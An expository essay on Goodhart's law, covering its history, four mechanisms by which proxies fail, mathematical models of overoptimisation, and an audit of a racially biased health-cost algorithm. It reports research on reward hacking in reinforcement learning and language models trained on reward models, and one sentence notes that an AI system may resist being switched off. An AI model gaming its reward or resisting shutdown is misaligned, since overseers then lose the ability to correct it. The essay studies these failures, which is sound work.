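# Goodhart's law and the proxy metrics given to optimised systems

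## What Goodhart's law says and how a proxy becomes a goal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want it to measure once they use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who presented a version of it at a conference on monetary economics in 1975. Social scientists adopted it first, and machine learning researchers now apply it to computer systems optimised for a number that rarely matches exactly what their builders care about.

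*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives an everyday example in which an organisation's leaders want staff to understand a topic better. Understanding is hard to see, so the leaders require everyone to attend a training session once a year. Everyone attends but mostly ignores the session.

Better understanding is the *intended goal*, what the people commissioning or using a system want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. Attendance is the *proxy*, a measurable quantity they use in its place. If the personnel department writes down a formula, such as the share of staff with a certificate by December, and runs the whole programme to raise it, that formula is an *objective function*, whose value a system works to raise or lower. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the system searches for good values of that function. A manager who occasionally glances at the attendance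 sheet probably learns something from it, because the people who turn up tend to be the ones who care. If everyone's bonus depends on the sheet, many people come for the bonus, and the manager learns very little from it.

People use proxies when the real goal is hard to measure. Testing what each employee understood costs money, finding out whether the training prevented accidents takes years, and some goals have no agreed unit. A goal given to a computer must also be expressed in numbers. Rudner and Toner imagine a robot that should carry a mug across a room, reasonably fast, without breaking the mug or anything else. Its designer has to turn that wish into a formula, with a term for keeping a distance from other objects and penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place. The robot's behaviour may then match neither the wish nor the formula. Still, many proxies are good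 enough. "Misclassify as few of these training images as possible" has served well in place of "classify any image correctly", and predicting the next word of a text has been a powerful, if imperfect, substitute for giving sensible replies.

Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside it, a little at a time, to improve the value of the objective function. For a model that makes predictions, the objective function usually measures errors against *labels*, the recorded outcomes the model has to predict. Amazon once built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the CVs of people the company had already hired. The label was in effect "Amazon hired this person", which is different from "this person is good at the job", and the tool marked down CVs containing words such as "women's". For a model that acts or writes, designers use a *reward*, a score that makes the behaviour that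 earned it more or less likely. In one boat-racing video game, a program trained on points scored highest by circling in a harbour and repeatedly catching fire, without ever finishing the race. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. For language models, the score often comes from a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgements how to score the first one's answers. In all these cases, the intended goal affects training only through the labels or the reward.

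### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, was writing versions of the idea from 1969, before it was called Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote the best-known version, in which Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it will face, and the more likely it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. Campbell was warning that this use can corrupt both the indicator and the process it measures.

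Campbell gave examples of both. Officials judged some American police departments by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, in the view of the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, some he had not committed. This raised the clearance rate but distorted sentencing. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to each pupil's gain in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell admitted that this evidence was mostly anecdotal, but the anecdotes are unusually specific about who did what and why.

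Goodhart was writing about a narrower subject, British monetary policy. In 1971 the Bank of England replaced direct controls on bank lending with a system that relied on market mechanisms such as interest rates. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) is an insider's account of the change. The Bank's economists had equations that related the amount of money people and firms held to incomes, prices and interest rates. These had fitted the preceding years quite well, and in 1972 one of the economists concluded that they were accurate enough to guide policy.

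The money-demand equations did not stay accurate. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank of England study, Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad definition of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, the forecasts were too low in nine of the ten quarters. Eight of those nine missed by more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty. For M1, the narrow definition, only two forecasts missed by that much.

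Hacche's main explanation for the old equation's failure was the reform itself. The big banks had previously agreed on interest rates among themselves. Now they were bidding against each other for large deposits, which gave companies a new reason to hold their wealth as money. This change could break the equation without anyone cheating. When Hacche added the interest rate on certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for such deposits), the growth of M3 became easier to explain.

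Goodhart drew on this experience in a paper presented in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) lists as the first to mention the law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation (*Goodhart's law*, 2018). The observation was that when several central banks adopted targets for some measure of money, the relationships seemed to break down worst for whichever measure each bank had picked. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could have disrupted the relationships for all the measures, but it is less clear why they would have disrupted those for the chosen measures most.

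The most quoted wording came 22 years later, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the spread of audit through British higher education. Strathern took the law from Keith Hoskin, who had written on accountability the year before, and restated it: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it reveals about any particular student.

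These three statements make different claims. Goodhart's is that a correlation that held under one policy tends to stop holding when the authorities rely on it. This can happen without bad behaviour, and Goodhart doesn't say whether anyone ends up worse off. Campbell's claim includes both bad behaviour and harm. Strathern's covers any measure, gives no mechanism, and drops Goodhart's cautious "tend to". Read strictly, it is only about whether the measure is still good as a measure. For example, a degree class can stop distinguishing between students without anyone learning less. People who cite Goodhart's law about a system that did harm often mean something closer to Campbell's claim.

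Economists also pair Goodhart's sentence with the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that a relationship observed under one policy cannot be used to predict the results of another if the relationship depends on the policy. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, finds Lucas slightly more hopeful than Goodhart, because a forecast that already includes people's likely reactions might still hold after the policy changes.

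### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which the link between a proxy and its goal breaks. In their basic set-up, someone cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, so they keep only the options where M exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure.

In *regressional* Goodhart the proxy is the goal plus noise, M = G + noise, and whoever picks the highest M also picks the luckiest noise. A basketball team that drafts on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get tall players and miss many good ones. The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. If goal and noise are independent, both follow a bell curve around zero, and both have the same spread, then an option that scores 10 on the proxy has an expected goal value of 5. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact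 measure escapes this. It is also the mildest of the four. With bell-shaped noise a higher M still means a higher expected G, so the chooser is disappointed but no worse off, and can discount high scores in advance. (Other kinds of noise are nastier, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the goal can then fall as the proxy climbs.)

The regressional effect may explain part of what puzzled Goodhart. Central banks chose whichever measure of money had tracked incomes most steadily up to then, and that steadiness was probably partly due to luck. This would explain why the chosen measures slipped back towards the others, but not why they did worst of all.

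*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which anyone observed the link between proxy and goal. Near the ground, wind speed rises with height, so height is a fair proxy for wind speed. Above the atmospheric boundary layer the relationship changes, and going higher may no longer help. The original data may not reveal this, since a straight line can fit a gentle curve well over a short stretch but badly beyond it. *Embedded Agency* rates this mechanism as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change can come suddenly as a system scales up.

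Both of these can occur when someone only selects among existing options. *Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention, in which someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the link with the goal. Steele's example is wedding rings. Ring sales in one season plausibly predict births a year or so later, but they don't cause them. If a government restricts ring sales to reduce births, couples will marry without rings or have children without marrying. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that something similar can happen with a language model. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score length, and picking answers by its scores will then yield longer answers that are no better.

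*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second party with aims of its own. The stock example is a story from colonial India, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras to collect it. The Texarkana contractors are a better-documented case. Whoever set the measure may have fully understood it when they chose it. It can also happen without payment, when one party exploits its knowledge of how another will select.

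The mechanisms often occur together, but they call for different precautions. Discounting high scores helps with noise but doesn't stop people from gaming the measure, as the cobra breeders did. More pressure generally makes all the mechanisms worse, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant think artificial intelligence makes the subject urgent. A stronger optimiser finds more of the lucky noise and moves further from the familiar range. Past some point, the proxy may keep rising while the intended goal falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

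### How the proxy becomes the goal

The Texarkana contractors had an obvious interest in arguing that the score was the goal, but managers come to believe much the same thing with less to gain. In 2012, the management accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler named this *surrogation*. For instance, a manager whose job is to raise customer satisfaction begins to believe that the survey score is the same thing as customer satisfaction.

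Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers tended to choose whatever maximised the measure, even when it worked against the strategy behind the measure. Pay tied to the measure made this worse but can't be the whole explanation, because the tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive and when they made chasing the measure cost the manager money. Paying people on several measures instead of one weakened the effect of incentives. Letting managers help select the strategy also reduced surrogation, but letting them only deliberate about it did not seem to. Paul Black and colleagues later found that showing managers a measure can cause surrogation even when no pay depends on it.

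Surrogation differs from gaming because someone who games a target knows that the score no longer reflects the goal. A manager who surrogates has stopped checking whether it does, and may well have been the person best placed to notice a problem.

Any optimised system raises three separate questions: whether the proxy is accurate, whether it stays accurate under pressure, and whether anyone should be pursuing the goal at all. Amazon's tool failed on accuracy because past hiring was a poor record of who would do the job well, and using it less aggressively would not have fixed that. The equation for M3 looked accurate until 1971 and failed when policy changed. Steele's wedding rings example raises the question about the goal, which is easy to miss because a reader can work out exactly why restricting ring sales won't reduce births without asking whether a government should be trying to reduce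 them.

Evidence can settle whether a proxy is accurate if someone measures the goal directly on at least a sample. Showing that it stays accurate requires evidence from after the pressure begins, and Hacche had to wait ten quarters for that. Statistics cannot settle whether to pursue the goal, and even careful writers tend to leave that question out. Rudner and Toner do note that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm, for instance if its designers are malicious or indifferent. But the two questions they recommend to policymakers are what objective the system has and what perverse behaviour that objective might encourage. They presume that the ideal objective for a social media platform is to maximise user engagement (clicks, time spent on the site) without radicalising some of the users, and do not ask whether a platform should maximise engagement at all.

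## When maximising a proxy lowers what it stands for

Many imperfect proxies do no harm. Step count leaves out most of what people mean by health, but someone who tries to double their step count will probably get healthier. Several researchers have built mathematical models to find out when optimising a proxy stops helping and starts doing harm. Some of the models cover proxies that leave out something people care about, and others cover proxies that measure the right thing with errors.

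### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of n numbers, one for each feature that people care about. More of any feature is better. A *true utility* function scores how well the state meets the intended goal, based on all n numbers. The proxy is a similar function of only some of the features. Every state has a cost, which rises with each feature, and only states within a fixed budget are feasible. Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

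The model assumes little about the optimiser except that it changes the state gradually, stays within the budget, and eventually gets the proxy as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Suppose the optimiser had settled on a state where some omitted feature was above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free up part of the budget, which the optimiser could use to improve a feature that does count towards the proxy. This would raise the proxy, so the original state can't have been its maximum.

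*Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper by Neth about the same model, gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can go below 0. Each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, so splitting the budget evenly gives the highest true utility. In the best feasible state, x and y are both about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64.

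Now suppose beauty is hard to measure and the optimiser maximises x alone. It ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where true utility is about 4.25. Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. From (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. From (2, 2), it rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, even though beauty falls to zero.

How true utility changes also depends on the optimiser's route. An optimiser might leave y unchanged until the budget runs out. From (3, 3), it can raise x to 3.58 without changing y, which brings true utility to 6.58, close to the best possible. After that, it has to trade beauty for happiness. It gives up 1.5 units of beauty per unit of happiness at first, and 19 by the end. From (2, 2), the same optimiser raises true utility from 4 to 6, then lowers it to 4.25. Both routes include a period of overoptimisation, but someone watching only x would see x rise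 throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in true utility with a made-up content recommender that had four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two features they used as the proxy, true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

The theorem also applies when people adopt a proxy only because it tends to correlate with the goal. If they care only about x but maximise y, x ends at its minimum. Neth suggests that this explains why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure. On this account, the two quantities may have risen together when resources were slack, but once the optimiser has used up the budget, raising one means lowering the other.

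### When a loss is certain

The theorem doesn't prove that an omitted feature reaching its floor leaves anyone worse off. To prove that it does, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level of true utility, the set of states that reach at least that level within the budget, ignoring the floors, is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the state in one direction forever will eventually break the budget or lower true utility below that level.

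They prove that optimising any incomplete proxy can leave true utility arbitrarily low if and only if Compactness holds. When it holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, optimisation ends at or below that level as long as the floor under an omitted feature is low enough. Neth's example satisfies Compactness. Lowering the floor for beauty from 0 to −10 raises the highest feasible happiness, x, only from 4.25 to 4.32, but beauty falls by ten units at that point, so true utility drops from 4.25 to −5.68.

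Neth objects that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the guarantee depends on floors that may not be low. The version that starts at (2, 2) satisfies Compactness, but nobody loses, since beauty can't go below 0. It is too strong because it excludes every true utility function that has a lower limit. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. This keeps all states in the same order, and the optimiser still ends up in the same bad corner, but Compactness now fails. The second objection seems right, since it would be odd if rescaling the utility numbers could make the problem go away.

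Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true utility. Combined with the theorem, this proves that maximising the proxy misses the best feasible state. It doesn't prove that people end up worse off than when they started, because the example satisfies Minimal Balance and people starting from (2, 2) still gain.

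*Actual Balance* depends on the starting point. It holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's state. Maximising the proxy must then eventually reduce true utility below its starting level. The condition holds at (3, 3), where today's state scores 6 and the best state without any beauty scores 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where today's state scores only 4. Checking the condition requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, without numerical values.

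Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion. The theorem already guarantees that the feature will reach its floor, so little is left to prove once someone grants that every such state is worse than the current one. Actual Balance is more useful as a question to ask before adopting a proxy. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its number of publications. Would its members accept papers of no significance if there were enough of them? If not, Actual Balance holds, and the department shouldn't keep maximising the count indefinitely. Doing so for a year or two might still help, because all these results concern the long run and don't specify how long that is.

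Neth also distinguishes two ways of measuring the loss. Compared with the best feasible state, the proxy in the example loses 2.40. Compared with the status quo, it loses 1.75 if the starting point is (3, 3) but gains 0.25 if it is (2, 2). The comparison with the best state matters when people could pursue true utility directly but would have to give up some utility to do so, because this is worthwhile as long as they give up less than 2.40.

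A proxy can include every feature people care about and still fail if it weighs them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every such feature but trade them off at different rates than people do. In some states, no feature can rise without another falling. If people rate any of these states very low, maximising some proxy of this kind leads to it. The paper's example is an automated restaurant manager whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it serves as many meals as possible and disregards satisfaction completely.

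This worst case occurs only when the proxy's weights are badly wrong. In Neth's example, maximising a proxy that weighs happiness twice as heavily as beauty gives a true utility of 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. The proxy has to weigh happiness at least nineteen times as heavily as beauty before maximising it leaves no beauty at all. Leaving beauty out of the proxy has the same effect. A rough guess at the weight of something hard to measure can therefore be much safer than omitting it, provided that it can be measured at all.

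### Proxies with errors

Other models start from regressional Goodhart, where the proxy M is the goal G plus an error and someone selects the highest scores. With independent, bell-shaped errors the expected goal still rises with the score, and a short calculation shows how fast for any size of error. Suppose G has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the options, and the error has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of ε. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the proxy has a variance of 1 + ε², and the goal contributes 1 of that. The expected goal at a score of m is the same share of the score:

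E[G | M = m] = m / (1 + ε²)

For a proxy score of 10, the expected value of the goal is 8 if the error has half the spread of the goal, and 2 if it has twice the spread. The correlation between proxy and goal shrinks among the top scorers because their scores are nearly the same, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that it shrinks extremely slowly when the errors are bell-shaped.

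This reassuring result depends on how often huge errors occur. Suppose ε = 1, but one option in a thousand also gets a 20-point bonus at random, regardless of its quality. Accepting every option that scores above 3 gives an average goal of about 1.7, since most of those options are good. Raising the threshold to 10 lowers the average to about 0. Hardly any option scores above 10 without the bonus, so nearly all those that pass have received it, and they are no better on average than a random pick.

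Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. When errors are heavy-tailed, an error can always be large enough to beat the best score achieved without one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general version. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the goal returns to its level without selection as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal grows without limit.

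Heavy tails also make a high correlation between proxy and goal less reassuring. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a rule of thumb under which a proxy that correlates with the goal at 0.9 may be risky when selecting less than about half of the options. Under the same rule, safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the paper's toy simulation of a recommendation algorithm, the designers underestimate how habit-forming its suggestions are. Proxy and goal correlate at 0.8 across 100,000 settings, but the setting with the highest proxy score reaches less than 2 per cent of the best available goal score.

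Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models. Developers who train a model on a reward usually add a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the penalty may achieve nothing. A model could answer exactly as before, except that once in 100,000 answers it produces one that is mistakenly scored at a million. That adds 10 to its average reward but hardly changes its behaviour, so the penalty stays small. If such answers are rarer and their scores more extreme, the penalty can be arbitrarily close to zero.

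Kwa and colleagues then tested whether two open-source reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They used one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and both to score random strings of text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one of the tests on random strings was ambiguous. A search for texts with extremely high scores found only small gains. This is decent evidence that these two reward models don't have the problem, though both are small by current standards and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

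It also doesn't explain the overoptimisation that other researchers have measured in language models trained on reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's error depends on the goal. In their example, the proxy is exact except for mediocre options, those with a goal between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the options with very high scores are then mediocre ones with lucky errors, so the expected goal never exceeds 1. If the errors instead affect only options with a goal between −2 and −1, strict selection produces options that are worse than average, even without heavy tails.

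Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption of independence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). They reach the more hopeful result that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when goal and error are both light-tailed, but the example with the bad options shows that this can't be true of every kind of dependence. They too find a case of overoptimisation when the error is heavy-tailed and the goal light-tailed.

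Maier, Maier and David (2025) use this mathematics in *Take Goodhart Seriously* to argue that there has to be a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. Optimisation stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, but it becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier by comparison. Nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose system, so nobody can measure the error's tail, and developers can't find out in advance where optimisation will stop helping.

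The premise about measurement is hard to dispute. Their further claim, that harm is the plausible default, is weaker. It rests on the number of ways in which a proxy for human preferences could go wrong, and even a large number doesn't settle how heavy the tail is. The proposal also has a problem if nobody can locate the breaking point, because there is then no way to tell whether a given limit is below it.

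### How often it happens in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) investigated how common overoptimisation is in this kind of training in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids for an agent to cross, grids with a cliff along one edge, and branching trees. For each world, they drew a true reward at random, along with a series of proxies that resembled it less and less. They then trained an agent on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure and recorded the true reward it earned.

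In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward began to fall at some point as optimisation pressure increased. The figure is reliable for the worlds tested, since it rests on 30,400 data points. It isn't an estimate for real systems, where designers choose proxies with some care but also optimise much harder and in far larger worlds.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with geometry. They describe each way of behaving by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a space with many dimensions. All the possible behaviours together fill a solid with flat sides. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further a behaviour lies in that direction, the more reward it earns.

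Training starts somewhere inside the gemstone and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the true reward points less than 90 degrees away from the proxy, the true reward rises too. When the path hits a wall, training has to move along the wall to keep raising the proxy. The new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward, which then starts to fall. This can happen again at each further wall. The walls limit training as the budget limits spending in Neth's example, where maximising x was harmless until the money ran out.

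The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designers are confident that the proxy and the true reward are at most 20 degrees apart. Then a step within 70 degrees of the proxy's direction can't lower the true reward, because it is at most 90 degrees from the true reward's direction. As training slides along more walls, its steps turn further from the proxy's direction, and the proxy rises more slowly for each unit of movement. At 70 degrees it rises at 34 per cent of its full rate, so the designers can stop when the rate drops below that. In general, the cut-off is the sine of the largest angle they consider possible between the proxy and the true reward.

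With the correct angle, this rule prevented every drop in the experiments. It also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most of them would still be rising.

Joar Skalse and colleagues found in 2022 that designers generally can't choose a proxy so well that they never need to stop maximising it. A proxy is unhackable if no change of behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. As Karwowski and colleagues summarise the result, only trivial proxies are guaranteed to be unhackable, whatever the world and the true reward. The gemstone makes this plausible, because if two directions differ at all, some step goes forwards along one and backwards along the other.

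Cross and colleagues have a similar result about testing a system before using it. In their example, a program controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states, one of which is a crash. The program can assign the crash the highest value even if its values match the operators' in the other three states. For worlds that vary continuously, they prove that no test of approximate agreement is strict enough to exclude every catastrophic proxy, because a proxy can assign high value to an arbitrarily small region of states that contains a disastrous one.

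Both results concern what is possible. Training may not take a harmful step even when one is available, and in four out of five of Karwowski's experiments it never did. Cross and colleagues call the spiked proxy unnatural and make no claim about how likely training is to produce one.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would need to supply to make a proxy safe for an extremely capable agent. They look at objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The designer has to identify safe outcomes, but the agent may be unable to reach any particular one, so the proxy needs to cover a long list of alternatives. If even the most reachable outcome is available only one time in a million, the list needs roughly a million entries. For an agent that maintains a company's software,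 they suggest that describing a single outcome could take terabytes, and that the list could contain millions or billions of outcomes.

The size of these numbers depends heavily on the assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real designers can generalize, so someone who marks one blackout as bad has implicitly marked most blackouts as bad. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes with equal value and argue that the number stays huge. But their argument rests on another strong assumption, that either all the outcomes in a cluster are reachable or none are.

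They also prove a theorem about weaker agents, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer supplies, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will do better than acting with no information. Past a certain level of capability, the same agent causes a catastrophe. This fits the rise and fall in the other models, and it is a reason to limit what an agent can do even when its objective is the best anyone could write. Like the proposal by Maier and colleagues, the theorem doesn't include a way to find the right level.

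### What the remedies need someone to measure

If the harm comes from features the proxy omits, one remedy is to forbid the optimiser to change them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility. In Neth's example, holding beauty at 3 and maximising happiness gives a true utility of 6.58. But people left beauty out because they couldn't measure it, and it is hard to hold something constant without measuring it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect protecting omitted features to remain difficult, since the list of them is long and partly unknown.

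Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider changing the proxy along the way. For each feature, they compute how much true utility a little extra spending on it would add, which they call its *sensitivity*. Suppose the optimiser in Neth's example has gone from (2, 2) to (4, 2), where the budget runs out. Spending on beauty now adds four times as much true utility as spending on happiness, so the proxy should switch from x to y. In the general version, the proxy always consists of the most and the least sensitive features, and the optimiser holds the others constant. They prove that this process ends at the best feasible state.

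Neth points out that this requires someone to be able to measure every feature, since any of them may have to enter the proxy at some point. Calculating sensitivities also requires knowing how true utility responds to each one. People who knew all that would hardly need a proxy. A less ambitious version uses only the features people currently care most about, and replaces them before others matter more. It guarantees improvement if the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it. Without the assumption that the optimiser wastes nothing, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately.

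A less demanding approach is to average several proxies, which helps a great deal if their errors are independent. In the bell-curve model with ε = 1, the expected goal is 8 when four proxies average 10, compared with 5 when a single proxy scores 10. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all four share, though, and proxies built from the same data or by the same people probably share many. Extra proxies also don't help with a feature that none of them includes, because the theorem about omitted features applies to combinations of proxies as well as to single ones.

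The remaining option is to stop optimising early, and the rule from Karwowski and colleagues for when to stop requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Designers could estimate this limit by paying experts to judge the true reward in a sample of cases. If the estimate is too high, they stop sooner than necessary and lose some reward. If it is too low, the rule's guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case they do as badly as if they had not planned to stop early.

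Neth suggests a version called "chill optimization", which needs even less information. People pursue the best proxy they have and stop when things seem to be getting worse, then look for a better proxy and start again. They only need to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, without putting a number on it or measuring every feature. From (2, 2), they would stop near (4, 2), with a true utility of 6 instead of the 4.25 they would end up with if they kept going.

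This is probably the most realistic of the remedies, but it can still fail. The damage may show up years after the change that caused it. An institution may have legal reasons to keep going, and an AI system may resist being switched off. People may also notice that things are getting worse but mistake the cause. A natural disaster or a hostile competitor can lower true utility while the optimiser is doing some good, and stopping the optimiser then makes matters worse.

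## Health-care cost in place of health need

Stopping optimisation early doesn't help if the proxy is wrong from the start. Many American hospitals run *high-risk care management* programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses, extra appointments with a primary care doctor and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals rely on software to find the patients who should get a place. By industry estimates, such commercial tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

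Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), audited one of the most widely used algorithms for estimating patients' health needs. Unusually for outside researchers, they had access to its inputs, scores and objective function, and to records of patients' later outcomes. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The disparity arose from the label the algorithm was trained to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care. Hospitals used the predicted cost as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

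### How cost became the label

The goal is to give places in the programme to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate directly because it means comparing how each patient would do with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, so developers train the system on cost instead.

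At the hospital in the study, the algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their predicted spending was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

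Cost looked like a sensible proxy for health need because insurers already record it for every patient, and sicker patients generally cost more. Saving money was also one of the programme's aims, and the patients with the highest future bills might offer the largest savings. The manufacturer was not unusual in choosing cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools.

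### What the audit found

The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same score by counting their active chronic conditions in the year the score applied to. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

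Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

To measure how this affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated a different allocation. They compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient was sicker. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

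The simulated share of 46.5 per cent shows that the gap was large, but ranking everyone by predicted health would change the shares less than the simulation did. The simulation used illnesses from the year being predicted, which no algorithm could have known in advance. It also only replaced White patients with Black ones, so a very sick White patient below the threshold stayed out.

### Why the accuracy check missed the fault

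One common check for bias is *calibration*, which asks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of their group. If R is the score and Y the outcome, the condition is

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The algorithm shows little racial bias when its scores are compared with patients' later costs, but it does show bias when they are compared with patients' illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

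Both results are possible because care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Even among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Lack of insurance can't explain this, since every patient was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting to appointments because of transport, jobs or child care, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which those with Black doctors accepted more preventive care. The audit doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

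Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. Suppose two patients will each have $8,000 in medical bills next year. One needs $8,000 worth of care and gets all of it, while the other needs $10,000 worth and gets 80 per cent of it. A model that predicted cost perfectly would give them the same score, even though the second patient needs more care.

Health-care cost already understated the needs of Black patients when developers chose it as the label, whereas the Bank of England's equation for M3 had fitted the data until the policy changed. The audit's explanation doesn't require anyone to have gamed the score. The simulation raised the share of Black patients at every threshold above the median, so the fault wasn't limited to extreme scores. Weaker optimisation would therefore have left the problem in place. Discounting all high scores, which works for random noise, would not have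 helped either, because these errors disadvantaged one group.

### Training on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms, again without race, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers tested all three on patients whose data they had not used in training. The table shows the share of each outcome found among the patients each algorithm ranked in the top 3 per cent.

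| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
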